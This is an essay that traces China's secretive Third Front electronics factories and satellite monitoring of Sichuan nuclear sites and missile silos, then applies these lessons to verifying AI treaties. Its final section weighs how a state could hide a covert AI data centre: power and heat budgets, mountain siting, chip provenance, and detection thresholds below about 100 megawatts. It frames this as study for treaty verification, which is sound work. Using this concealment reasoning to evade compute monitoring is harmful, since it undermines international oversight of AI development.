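The CIA's *Science and Technology in Communist China Through 1970* shows what foreigners knew about Chinese computing just before the industry moved inland. Several American intelligence agencies contributed to this top-secret study and approved it on 3 June 1965, ten months after China's leaders backed the Third Front. The analysts rated the best Chinese digital computer, the 16-K, somewhat below the IBM 7090, an American machine on sale since 1959. They thought about a dozen factories were making computers, mostly special-purpose analog machines, which calculate with varying quantities such as voltages rather than digits. Computers were so scarce that officials had to ration time on them even for priority economic and military work.

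The analysts knew more about components. At least 70 types of germanium transistor were readily available, even to radio amateurs, and Chinese factories made about 200 types of vacuum tube. The study names tube plants in Beijing and Nanjing and mentions two more in Chengdu. One of the Chengdu plants made magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves for radar, but the American analysts did not know how many it made or how good they were.

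Published research was an important source for the analysts. They knew of about 100 Chinese papers on semiconductor devices from the previous ten years, by some 70 authors, and thought the theoretical ones were as good as work in leading American journals. China could have cut off this source by stopping publication, without moving any factories.

The Americans may have underestimated Chinese work on silicon. They saw no sign of Chinese-made silicon transistors, which mobile military radios needed because they work over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones. Yet according to a 2024 article in Yongchuan's local newspaper, the Defence Ministry's 13th Research Institute made China's first usable silicon integrated circuit, a chip that combines several components, in the early 1960s. If that date is right, the Americans missed a major result from a military laboratory. But the article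 gives no exact year and is about a museum that celebrates the industry's pioneers, so the circuit may have come later.

Computers for weapons are harder to assess. *“两弹一星”与中国计算机* (Xu and Si, 2025) describes how China developed its computers in step with the atomic bomb, missile and satellite programmes that used them. The American analysts compared some recent Chinese analog machines with early missile-control computers, but censors removed part of the paragraph containing that comparison, so it is unclear how much the analysts knew about the computers in the weapons programmes.

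### Factories that founded factories

By 1980 the interior held more than half of China's electronics production capacity and workforce, according to Meyskens's book. The main plants were in Sichuan, Shaanxi and Guizhou. In 1969 and 1970 the number of electronics factories nationwide more than doubled, to over twenty times the 1965 figure. No more than about 400 enterprises of all kinds moved inland, so relocation probably explains only a small part of this growth. Most of the factories must have been new, and many were probably small.

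The army had gained influence over economic policy by then. *中国の「三線建設」（II)* (1993), the second part of a Japanese study of the Third Front, describes how military representatives entered ministries that the Cultural Revolution had paralysed. The second burst of construction was therefore more military and reflected Lin Biao's ideas.

Ministries often made an existing factory responsible for founding a new one. *Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project* (Kendall 2025) describes this practice at Base 083, the military electronics complex in Guizhou. The base had nine factories around its headquarters at Duyun, ten around Kaili and, from the mid-1970s, two near Zunyi. It also had research institutes, a storage depot and a communications station at Duyun. Two of the Kaili factories, Yongguang and Yuguang, had the following origins.

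| Factory | Code number | City or area | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Tube Factory | 774 | Beijing | The state, with Soviet help |
| Hongguang | 773 | Chengdu | Had help from Beijing Tube Factory |
| Guoguang | 776 | Chengdu | Had help from Beijing Tube Factory |
| Yaguang | 970 | Chengdu | Guoguang and a Nanjing factory |
| Yongguang | 873 | Kaili | Yaguang and Beijing Tube Factory |
| Yuguang | 771 | Kaili | Guoguang and Hongguang |

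Most Base 083 factories took three or four years to begin operating. Yongguang's first recruits arrived in 1966, and the factory was working by 1970. It stood in Goat Horn Valley, a curved side valley near Kaili, with Yuguang one valley away.

Planners put some electronics factories in cities rather than in the mountains. They placed Yaguang beside Guoguang in an industrial district of Chengdu, despite a central order to keep Third Front projects out of such places. The Long March Factory, another Base 083 plant, stood close to the centre of Kaili.

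American analysts already knew of some of the parent factories. Their 1965 study names one tube plant in Beijing, almost certainly the Beijing Tube Factory, and two in Chengdu, probably Hongguang and Guoguang. Anyone who learned where those factories had sent staff could have located the new plants and guessed roughly what they made.

An analyst might also have guessed a plant's business from its code number. Four of the six numbers in the table fall between 771 and 776, and three of those belonged to older plants in known cities, which could have suggested that plant 771 was in the same business. This is an inference from the list, and the method could mislead, because a microelectronics institute in Xi'an also has the number 771.

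### Chip research in Yongchuan and Xi'an

In March 1968 the state decided to set up an integrated-circuit unit around the 13th Institute's team at Yongchuan, near Chongqing. Zhang Yizhu (2023), a reporter for Chongqing Daily, traces the Chongqing chip institute of the state electronics group CETC to young people who came to the region for the Third Front. Zhang also writes that China's first large-scale integrated circuit, a chip with far more components than earlier ones, came from Chongqing. The Yongchuan team probably made the chip, though Zhang's profile of the institute is flattering.

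The 771 Institute in Xi'an designs and makes microelectronic parts for China's main state space company. The Project 2049 Institute (2020), an American research group, traces it to a unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called the 156 Engineering Office. Xi'an lies in the Third Front region but is an old city, so location alone does not show that the siting rule put the 771 Institute there. By 2020 its location and function were public, but the Project 2049 Institute could not tell how it divided its work with a sister institute in Beijing, or whether the two competed.

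### Rules for the people inside

The Party tried to keep the programme secret partly by screening the workers it sent. Before a transfer, officials checked that a worker had no foreign contacts and did not belong to a group the Party distrusted, such as landlords or "rightists". Meyskens explains that they wanted people who would put up with hardship and not reveal the programme to enemies at home or abroad.

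The checks did not catch everyone. A retiree whom Kendall calls Old Wang started as a temporary construction worker in 1966. His family was very poor but politically unacceptable, so he lied about his family background when he applied for a permanent job, and he was hired.

Workers were not supposed to tell even their families where their factory was, and they gave a post-office box number as their address. One company town received its deliveries through a box in Chengdu, according to the Australian Consulate-General Chengdu, so its address revealed the region but not the valley.

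Workers also received a "subsidy to keep secrets", and about three-quarters of the work units that Meyskens studied for his book paid more than the industrial norm. An urban worker who refused a posting could lose Party membership and the right to work in a state enterprise. That penalty was presumably meant mainly to fill jobs that few city people wanted. But work units also provided housing and schools, so employees who got into trouble for talking could lose much more than their wages.

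### What people knew anyway

Some retirees told Kendall that the secrecy had been superficial. One claimed that everybody soon learned where the factories were and what they made, and that a report about an electronics base in Guizhou had appeared in Japan while his factory was still under construction. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show who in Japan knew or how they found out. The Beijing Tube Factory had sent equipment imported from Japan to Duyun, so a supplier might have asked where it went.

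*中国の「三線建設」（I)* (1993), the first part of the Japanese study, however, notes that China did not disclose the Third Front projects abroad until the 1980s, and that even the name was unknown outside China. Both accounts could be true, because a foreigner could have heard of a base in Guizhou without knowing that it belonged to a national programme.

People living near Kaili almost certainly knew about the factories. Some early workers lodged in village houses, and the authorities had to negotiate with farmers for land. A local construction company built the Yongguang factory with help from soldiers. When the base needed a nearby source of fasteners, a local cork factory switched to making them.

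Temporary rural builders took knowledge home when a job ended. Meyskens writes that these workers often kept about six yuan a month after their home units took a share, compared with normal earnings of eleven to fifteen yuan a year. Their families would have noticed the money and probably asked where it came from.

Training spread knowledge of the new factories much farther. Base 083 sent local recruits to factories and schools in Beijing, Nanjing, Tianjin and Chengdu, some for up to three years. A woman from the Nanfeng Factory spent a year at its parent plant in Beijing, which lent trainees a vehicle for Sunday trips to Tiananmen Square and the Great Wall. Their instructors knew what the new plant would make, and the trainees met many other people.

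Product details may have been easier to keep secret than locations. Kendall's acquaintances considered the products the most secret part of the work, and a villager who saw a workshop might not have known what a semiconductor was.

Some people remained careful even after the factories had closed. In 2015 a friend of a friend in Kaili warned Kendall that Third Front retirees might take him for a spy, and a descendant of workers joked that Kendall's questions would have brought the police in the 1970s.

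### A secret complex or an ordinary factory?

Meyskens describes the Third Front as a secret military complex that was part of China's Cold War defences. Managers organised workers into military units, and the day began with exercises and included regular readings of Mao.

Kendall thinks later museums and documentaries have made life there seem more unusual than it was. He argues that the Third Front extended normal work-unit practice into difficult terrain. The code numbers are his best evidence, because factories in Beijing and Chengdu also had them, as did the old tube factories that the CIA knew about. A number alone therefore did not mean that a plant was part of a special programme.

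He makes a similar case about the closed factory community. Chinese newspapers in the 1980s and 1990s used the term "small society" for work units in many parts of the country, and repeated the joke that a factory had everything except a crematorium. Work units in remote valleys came closest to their planners' ideal because they did not have to compete with neighbours for land. At the Beijing Tube Factory, by contrast, workers' housing was scarce and a couple of bus stops away.

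This argument is convincing about daily life but only partly settles the question of secrecy. Ordinary Chinese factories may also have been secretive, but Kendall notes that locally run factories paid less attention to recruits' political background, so the Third Front did differ in its vetting. His evidence also comes mainly from people whose factories later moved to Guiyang, and workers left behind in bankrupt factories may remember the period differently.

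The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the state used an existing institution for a secret purpose. Officials could add stricter vetting and a box number to the ordinary work unit instead of inventing a new kind of closed town for electronics workers.

### Why so little reached foreigners

The mountains reduced contact with outsiders. Before the Hunan–Guizhou railway opened, travelling from Beijing to Kaili meant more than two days and nights on a train, then a dangerous road over the Miaoling mountains. Workers had one rest day a week. Retirees recalled little contact with nearby villages apart from trips to market, and said many local Miao and Dong people could not speak Mandarin.

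Newspapers started to write about the factories in the 1980s, although the valleys were as remote as before. In 1988 *Guizhou Daily* printed promotional material on a Base 083 plant, and such articles even gave a factory's address and telephone number. The *People's Daily* described the location, history and products of the Hualian Factory in Kaili without mentioning the Third Front. Kendall explains that the programme's name was by then embarrassing rather than secret.

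This suggests that the lack of an open press had protected the factories more than distance had. The evidence is imperfect, because the government relaxed secrecy and allowed the publicity at the same time. Still, thousands of people knew about Base 083 in the early 1970s. They could tell friends and relatives, but they had no newspaper to tell and very little chance of meeting a foreigner.

The rules mattered most alongside that silence. They made people cautious in their letters and helped keep the subject out of print, but they could not stop workers, builders and neighbours from learning about the factories.

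### Lost engineers and the return to cities

Dispersal weakened the older factories that had to support it. In its first official Third Front task, the Beijing Tube Factory sent about 800 workers, 300 pieces of machinery, and beds, chairs and tables to a plant in the south-west, at a cost of around 600,000 yuan. The Beijing factory then lost semiconductor staff to Yongguang, and Japanese equipment and more staff to Duyun and Yinchuan. Kendall writes that these losses devastated its new semiconductor production.

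These transfers probably did more harm than can be seen from the numbers alone. A semiconductor process depends on small adjustments that people learn by working together, so a team split between distant sites would have had to relearn some of them.

Remote plants also had fewer civilian customers. Wu and Qian (2021), in *中国半导体工业技术体系的起步与成长（1949—1978）*, conclude that the civilian market stimulated innovation in Chinese semiconductors. A factory in a Guizhou valley that worked mainly for the military would have missed much of that stimulus. It was also farther from imported equipment and foreign journals, on which Chinese electronics relied heavily in 1965. It is hard to measure how much these disadvantages slowed research, but if Zhang Yizhu's claim about the large-scale circuit from Chongqing is right, they did not stop it.

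Isolation did more obvious damage once people could leave, because those best able to leave were often the hardest for the factories to replace. A retiree whom Kendall calls Old Liu recalled that educated staff had come willingly but found conditions harsh, and in the 1980s used their connections to get back to the cities. Local recruits like him lacked the qualifications to follow, and he described his attitude as being "satisfied with having no choice".

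Many skilled people did stay, but their factories no longer had enough for them to do. In a note to Liu Honghai's *论我国三线企业的根本性改造*, an article on reforming Third Front enterprises, the editor complains that large numbers of talented scientists and much of their equipment lay idle in these areas, and appeals to readers working there to send in ideas.

Managers had to find civilian products as military orders fell. Hualian made parts for tape recorders, and Yuguang joined the Kaili Glass Factory to set up a bottle plant. Even factories with successful products still had to run their own schools and housing because of their location. Newspaper commentators complained that directors were spending time on employees' welfare, and even their marriages, instead of managing production. A city could have provided one school or hospital for several enterprises, but an isolated factory had to pay the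 whole cost itself.

From the mid-1980s the government let loss-making Third Front plants close and helped others leave the mountains. Base 083's headquarters, renamed China Zhenhua Electronics Corporation, moved to the edge of Guiyang, the provincial capital, in the 1990s. Six of the base's 21 factories went with it, and a seventh moved in part. The company put the six factories side by side, next to a single residential area, the kind of cluster the siting rule had forbidden. Most of the other factories went bankrupt, and by the early 2010s only one Third Front factory was still operating in Kaili.

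## The Sichuan weapons sites under today's satellites

Most of the electronics factories around Kaili went bankrupt, but Zitong and Pingtong, two nuclear weapons sites in the valleys of Sichuan, are growing. China built them under the Third Front to shelter weapons work from attack, and seems to have been investing in them again since about 2019, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1972 report included a suspected weapons complex called "Tzu-t'ung", which is almost certainly Zitong. Private analysts now publish details of individual walls and vents at the two sites.

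### New buildings in old valleys

Renny Babiarz, who analyses satellite images and maps, led a study of about half a dozen Chinese sites. He worked for the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna and VERTIC, a verification research group in London. The Washington Post published the results in December 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same article as *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds* (2025). The New York Times published further findings in February 2026.

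The two sites seem to make different parts of the same weapon. The core of a warhead, called a pit, is usually a sphere of plutonium. Ordinary high explosives around it squeeze the plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The shock has to reach the pit from all sides at once, so designers need many test explosions, which they can do without plutonium.

Pingtong is the only Chinese plant that analysts have publicly linked to making pits. Its main building has a ventilation stack about 110 metres high and stands behind a double fence, according to Hindustan Times' *Satellite images from China show expansion of secret nuclear weapons facilities*, which reports the New York Times findings. Machining plutonium creates dust that is dangerous to breathe, so the work needs powerful ventilation, and new vents are a useful clue to it.

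Zitong, a group of separate areas, is probably the main source of the explosive parts, according to analysts and earlier American government assessments. It has domed chambers for test explosions and a shock tube about 600 metres long, in which engineers can imitate the blast of a nuclear weapon to see how a new warhead design withstands it.

| Site | What is new | Date | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
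| Pingtong | Fencing that more than doubles the secured area | About 2020 to 2025 | Security |
| Pingtong | Construction or upgrades in at least 10 places | About 2020 to 2025 | Some of it near the suspected pit building |
| Pingtong | Vents and heat-dispersing equipment on the main building | Seen in images from 2022 to 2026 | Refurbishment of the suspected pit building |
| Zitong | Long security wall | Under construction since about 2021 | Security |
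| Zitong | Large cleared tracts | Probably from 2023 | More facilities, of unknown type |
| Zitong | Building of about 40,000 square metres | Finished in 2024 | "Could be" for assembling and handling warhead parts |
| Zitong | Bunkers and ramparts | Seen in images from 2022 to 2026 | "Likely" explosives tests |
| Zitong | Complex with extensive piping | Seen in images from 2022 to 2026 | Consistent with hazardous materials |

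Some rows may overlap. The complex with the piping, for example, could be the same as the large building finished in 2024.

In September 2026 the Telegraph published an investigation of seven sites, which nuclear-news' *Revealed* (2026) summarises. At the suspected pit plant, presumably Pingtong, the Telegraph found a support town with new apartment blocks, an athletics field and a depot for staff buses. It also reported a 600-metre blast tube at another site. This is probably the tube at Zitong that the Washington Post had described nine months earlier as 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) long.

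The support town resembles the old work unit, and it too can reveal information about the plant it serves. Housing at the Jiuquan steelworks helped CIA analysts interpret the plant when it was half-built. At Pingtong, new apartment blocks suggest that the workforce is growing, and an observer could count the buses to estimate roughly how many people work a shift.

### How analysts decide what a building is for

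The dates in the table are fairly secure, because a wall that is missing from one picture and present in the next must have gone up in between. Analysts are less certain what the sites are for. They start with written sources, including declassified government documents and academic papers, and look for places with the structures those sources lead them to expect. They also compare the buildings with known weapons plants in other countries and study how military vehicles move around them. Babiarz thinks Pingtong's layout resembles that of pit plants elsewhere, and another analyst has compared it with Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American warheads.

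These comparisons are only as reliable as the examples behind them. Open Nuclear Network's *High-Explosives Testing in Nuclear Weapons Programmes* acknowledges that analysts who use public sources have paid little systematic attention to such testing. It draws on work about North Korea, another secretive state. Domes and a shock tube are distinctive enough to make explosives work at Zitong likely. A large hall with pipes is much less distinctive, so the "could be" in Babiarz's assessment of the 2024 building is warranted.

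The reliance on old documents can also make the evidence circular. If a modern analyst identifies Zitong partly from American assessments, and a later American assessment cites that analyst, the two will agree without being independent. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, warn of this "echo chamber effect" in research on China's arsenal generally. Their own annual survey cites Babiarz for the improvements at both sites, and the newspaper reports of December 2025 and February 2026 rest mainly on his work. But Hui Zhang, the Harvard specialist, gave some outside support for the reading of the bunkers when he examined the findings for the New York Times and explained why a weapons programme would need such blast tests.

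News reports can also make an old site sound newly discovered. In May 2026, the American public radio station WLRN carried a broadcast in which a reporter said Babiarz had discovered a new nuclear production facility in the Sichuan mountains that year (WLRN, 2026). Babiarz then named it as Zitong. American intelligence had suspected the complex for 54 years, though the new building may well have been a discovery.

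### More floor space, but how many warheads?

Babiarz says the investment indicates an improved ability to produce warheads, and adds that China could be using it to modernise the warheads it already has. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, likewise thinks the work could mean better warheads, more of them, or both. A photograph of a larger plant cannot show which is happening, because the same building could make either replacements for worn-out pits or additional ones.

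Heavy construction at a weapons site doesn't necessarily mean higher output. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and said production had slowed compared with earlier years, though both sites were under heavy construction in that period. A plant may make less while builders are refitting it, so the two findings are compatible, but anyone judging production from the building work alone would probably have expected it to rise.

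Outsiders also disagree about how many warheads China has the material to make. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate of 3,878 and a range of 860 to 1,300 from Swegle and Yeaw, who counted only plutonium. The lower range seems to depend more on the history of plutonium production than on anything visible today. At 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, 860 and 1,300 correspond almost exactly to the totals of 3,450 and 5,200 kilograms that Swegle and Yeaw compared. The difference between those totals depends partly on when the Guangyuan reactor closed. Uncertainty about old reactors may therefore still account for more than 400 possible warheads, even with better satellite images of Pingtong.

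Past American forecasts are another reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues, who recount these errors, now estimate about 620 warheads. They can reach the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 of them to missiles for new silos, so their estimate is not fully independent of it.

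The Chinese government has said little about any of this. Its officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated and "sensationalized". Its stated policy is to keep nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, but it has never said how large that minimum is. It has not reported its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, since 2017. Without such declarations, foreign analysts have no official total, reliable or not, to check their estimates against.

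### What has changed since CORONA

Cloud and infrequent satellite passes probably left American analysts without a good picture of Heping for more than three years. Analysts today have many more chances to get one. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the American company Planet had more than 200 satellites in 2021 and said they photographed all the land on Earth every day. These daily pictures are fairly coarse, but an analyst can use them to notice a change and then order a sharper picture of the same spot.

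Radar satellites solve much of the cloud problem. They send out their own microwaves, so they can work at night and through overcast skies like those of the Sichuan basin. *Satellite images reveal surge in building activity at Iranian nuclear site* (Gooch, 2026) describes how researchers at an American think tank used radar to study Pickaxe Mountain, which analysts think holds two deeply buried tunnel complexes. The researchers compared six years of radar images to find places where the ground had changed. They combined these with ordinary images from three other sources, including very sharp ones from July 2026, and concluded that workers were excavating. The images could show digging around the mountain but not the equipment inside it.

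The six years matter as much as the radar. In 1965 an interpreter could compare the factory near Peng Hsien only with whatever earlier film existed. A commercial archive may now contain hundreds of pictures of a valley that nobody had reason to study when the satellite took them. Once analysts suspect a site, they can go back and date each wall and road. To avoid this, builders would have to keep a site inconspicuous from the first day of work, since hiding it later does not remove the earlier pictures.

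More people can now study these sites by satellite, too. The Federation of American Scientists publishes *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, which teaches beginners the work in four steps, from establishing the context to drawing conclusions. In an earlier project, analysts from the federation and another group published commercial satellite pictures of a Chinese submarine cave and the weapons laboratory at Mianyang, in Sichuan. A newspaper presented the pictures as evidence of a nuclear build-up, but the cave and its submarines had existed for nearly three decades, and only the public's ability to see them was new.

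Governments still hold unpublished information and choose when to release it. In 2020 American officials declassified pictures of growth at Mianyang and at a reactor complex near Leshan, also in Sichuan, five years before Babiarz's findings appeared. The Washington Times reported that the release was part of an effort to press China into arms control talks. The officials said the Leshan complex had grown to about 20 times the size of the reactor that stood there in 2010. That figure compares a whole complex with one reactor and does not show how much more material the complex could make.

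### Missile silos in the open desert

The clearest test of private monitoring came in 2021, when analysts outside government found two of the three missile silo fields that China was building in its northern deserts. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth reported the first, near Yumen in Gansu, in early July. Later that month, the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* described another near Hami in Xinjiang, 380 kilometres to the north-west. An analyst at a US Air Force research institute identified the third, known as Yulin, in Inner Mongolia.

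| Field | Silos | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 120 | 1,110 square kilometres |
| Hami | 110 | 1,030 square kilometres |
| Yulin | 90 | 830 square kilometres |

Analysts found the Hami field less than five months after work began there at the start of March 2021. By then, domes covered at least 14 silos and crews had cleared the ground for 19 more. Yumen took longer to find. Kristensen and colleagues date the start of the whole programme to March 2020. If work at Yumen began then, the field went unreported for about 15 months. Satellites photographed it throughout, but daily coverage made little difference until somebody looked at the right part of the desert.

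Finding the first silo field probably made the second easier to find. At both Yumen and Hami, the silos stand about 3 kilometres apart in an almost perfect triangular grid, so an analyst who had seen one field knew what to look for. Kristensen and colleagues point out that Chinese bases in general now follow standard layouts, which helps outsiders recognise them. The scattered workshops of the Third Front, each fitted into its own valley, had much less of a pattern for photo-interpreters to recognise.

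Some analysts suggested that Beijing wanted foreigners to see its 320 silos, since a state trying to hide them would hardly have built them in regular grids on open desert. James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert quoted by Good Authority, thought China might be playing an elaborate "shell game", in which the silos are visible but an enemy does not know which contain missiles. On the Pentagon's figures, China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. An attacker that could not tell which ones were loaded would have to target all 320, using about three times as many warheads as it would need against the loaded silos alone.

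Under that arrangement, China would reveal the location and function of the silos but hide their status. This seems to be working so far, at least against private analysts. Korda and his colleagues have watched all three fields without finding enough evidence to confirm the Pentagon's count. Korda suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications instead. In April and May 2024, he and his colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, too low to let a missile in. They think crews were repairing or replacing faulty lids, a problem American intelligence had already reported. They describe the covers as both camouflage and weather protection, and the covers would have hidden the work in either case.

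Whether Beijing wanted the attention is less certain. According to WLRN's broadcast, Chinese state media were calling the silo fields wind farms until 2024, which would be odd if the fields were a display meant to deter an enemy. The government has neither denied the fields' existence nor openly acknowledged them, but retired senior officials have reportedly defended them in private, saying that China had to expand because it feared an American first strike.

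A simpler explanation is that China let the silos be seen because hiding them was impractical. It needed room for hundreds of silos far from the coast, and the fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Its planners must have assumed that American spy satellites would find them. Good Authority notes that US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, all but confirmed the private analysts' discovery on Twitter and had probably known about the fields long before. The discovery may have surprised newspaper readers more than it surprised either government.

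China still uses mountains to protect its weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not destroy all the missile launchers in tunnels across China's mountain ranges. Unlike a pit plant with a 110-metre stack, a mobile launcher can move once its tunnel is known. The mountains still give Zitong and Pingtong some protection, since ridges can absorb blast, but they no longer hide the outside of the buildings.

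### The strategic hinterland

China's current leaders also want more industry in the interior. In December 2023 the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where the Party sets economic policy, called for building up a national "strategic hinterland". On 18 July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on reform that repeated the phrase and also called for backup capacity in key industries.

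The resolution lists this among measures to make industrial and supply chains more resilient and secure, alongside better national reserves. The same passage includes integrated circuits, machine tools and industrial software among the industries to be strengthened. The stated aim is for China to keep producing if war, sanctions or another crisis cuts off a supplier or a region. Neither text calls for hiding plants or for anything like the siting rule's dispersal into mountains.

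Beijing announced the strategic hinterland publicly but kept the Third Front's name out of the *People's Daily* until 1978. However, public documents are weak evidence about secret orders. The planners of 1964 also put survival first, and their demand for concealment appeared in internal papers meant for the leadership alone. China could be building ordinary backup factories openly while keeping a few military ones secret.

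It is also hard to tell which new factories result from the policy. Neither text names a plant, and a company might build near Chengdu or Chongqing for the cheap hydropower, local suppliers or skilled workers. Counting every new factory there as part of a new Third Front would exaggerate the programme's size.

A backup factory also has practical reasons to stay visible. It can replace a coastal plant quickly only if it already has trained staff, working suppliers and enough orders to keep its equipment in use. Many Third Front factories lacked these and produced little or nothing. If a chip plant sells to ordinary customers, they have to know what it makes, and its location is hard to hide from the people who deliver its supplies.

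## What carries over to hidden computing, and what does not

A covert computing site is a data centre for advanced AI whose existence or purpose a state hides from other states. China could put one where it put Third Front plants, in a mountain valley or a cave, and it still has much of the power over land, workers and newspapers that the Third Front relied on. The comparison is weaker for equipment, because only a few companies make the chips and a site that opens ten years late may be useless.

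Researchers who study hidden computing take their precedents mainly from arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points to the shared monitoring that nuclear weapons treaties allow. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) mentions the inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency. No study of hidden computing appears to use the Third Front as a test case, so comparisons between the two are inferences from the history.

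### Half a million chips

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI computing and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In one branch, a covert project has the computing capacity of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

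The covert project therefore has 0.25 per cent of the world's computing. In the scenario, about half of the world's computing goes to AI research and development, so the covert project has roughly 0.5 per cent as much as open research does.

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would need 650 megawatts. Teague and colleagues allow about 150 megawatts per 100,000 because they include the network switches, which would raise the total to 750 megawatts. *AI 2040*'s covert project would use more than twice as much power as xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, which needed about 300 megawatts according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Nearly all of the covert project's electricity would turn into heat, so a data centre of this size would have to get rid of about as much heat as one of China's 600-megawatt plutonium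 reactors.

Newer chips would reduce these figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, while Scher and Thiergart use about 1.6 for chips. Chips made in 2027 would be about five years newer than Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Over five years, these rates compound to 4.3 and 10.5, which would cut 650 megawatts to about 150 or 62.

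The plan's supplement on covert projects gives a wider range of sizes. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China hides the diversion and the United States polices the deal competently. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. The covert project in the scenario's branch is a third of that size.

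| Covert stock, in H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Power at H100 efficiency | Power with chips five years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 260 MW | 25 to 60 MW |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 650 MW | 62 to 150 MW |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1,950 MW | 190 to 450 MW |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3,640 MW | 350 to 840 MW |

The table is approximate because the supplement's percentages apply to the day the deal starts, while the 200 million figure applies to the start of 2029. A real stock would also mix old and new chips, so its power use would probably fall between the last two columns.

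Observers could notice a 650-megawatt data centre but miss a 62-megawatt one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI maps American data centres from satellite pictures and public documents. Even for ordinary commercial buildings in a country with a free press, the group warned that it could miss many sites under 100 megawatts and that its estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

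### What a state could do again

China's control of land helps less with concealment than it did in the 1960s, when the authorities could resettle the people of Baitao and take the town off the map. They could still close a valley to visitors today, but commercial satellites would keep photographing it, so the closure would mainly protect what is inside the buildings.

Control of information has held up better. Third Front workers told friends and relatives about their factories, but without an open press, little of that knowledge reached foreigners. Chinese state media called the new missile silos wind farms until 2024. But the state has much less control over the records of foreign chip makers, shippers and satellite companies.

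The state could certainly find enough builders, as it did at Fuling. A finished data centre would probably need far fewer people than a factory town, with fewer families and fewer trips home, so fewer people could reveal it.

Cost is unlikely to prevent a state that once paid for the Third Front from building hidden computing facilities. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated 7 billion dollars. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state might spend billions on a secret AI project and billions more on avoiding detection.

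It is less certain that a state would accept the same kind of waste. China's leaders tolerated idle arms factories because a factory that made almost nothing in 1975 could still count as a reserve for a future war. That reason would not apply to an idle data centre, because its chips would lose much of their value within a few years as newer ones did the same work with less electricity.

China's experience of tunnelling is relevant to hidden computing. At Fuling, soldiers dug a hall inside a mountain for a reactor that was to be cooled with river water. A data centre producing 650 megawatts of heat would need nearly 16 cubic metres of water per second if the water warmed by 10 degrees, only slightly more than the reactor was to use. The planners evidently thought they could remove that much heat from a mountain, although they never had to prove it. A data centre inside a mountain would still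 need power lines and a water outlet, which could not be hidden underground.

A cave might also help computers survive an attack, which was the siting rule's main purpose. Teague and colleagues point out that states would have reason to look for a rival's computers even without a treaty, because deterrence in AI depends on knowing where they are.

### What the planners of 1964 did not need

When a Shanghai factory sent its lathes inland, the Chinese state owned both the factory and its destination, and no foreigner had to keep a record of the move. Advanced chips usually leave records with foreign companies. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants in the world that fabricate leading AI chips. Those plants depend on even scarcer equipment, such as machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A covert project that used foreign chips would therefore depend on companies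 whose records its government doesn't control. Chinese-made chips would avoid this problem, but foreign analysts could try to estimate how many the Chinese plants produce and compare that with the number in known data centres.

Chips are harder to trace once they have left the factory. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear materials, but they concede that a lost chip is hard to find because it looks much like other computer hardware. Debris in the air can show what a nuclear bomb contained, as it did after China's first test. A data centre uses no ore and leaves no radioactive debris, and its product is a computer file. A foreign government might infer from the behaviour of a powerful new model that a hidden data centre existed, but it could not tell from the model where the data centre was.

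Skilled people are also harder to replace. Base 083 in Guizhou could train local recruits as electronics workers, but Scher and Thiergart think that only hundreds to thousands of people know enough to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Many of them publish, and foreign colleagues might notice if several stopped at once. CIA analysts in 1965 could similarly follow Chinese semiconductor research through published papers. Moving such people to a secret site would also weaken the teams they left, as it did at the Beijing Tube Factory. Scher and Thiergart expect AI systems to take over some AI research relatively early, so this constraint may not last.

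The greatest difference is the pace of AI development. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The reactor at Guangyuan took a little over four years to build. If training efficiency kept improving at the estimated rate, the same job would need about one-eightieth as much computing by the end of a project that long.

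This progress could help a late project if its leaders only wanted to reach a fixed level of capability, since that would take fewer chips each year. A delay would hurt much more if they wanted to match their rivals, who could use the same methods on far more chips.

### Does a slow tunnel make the chips old?

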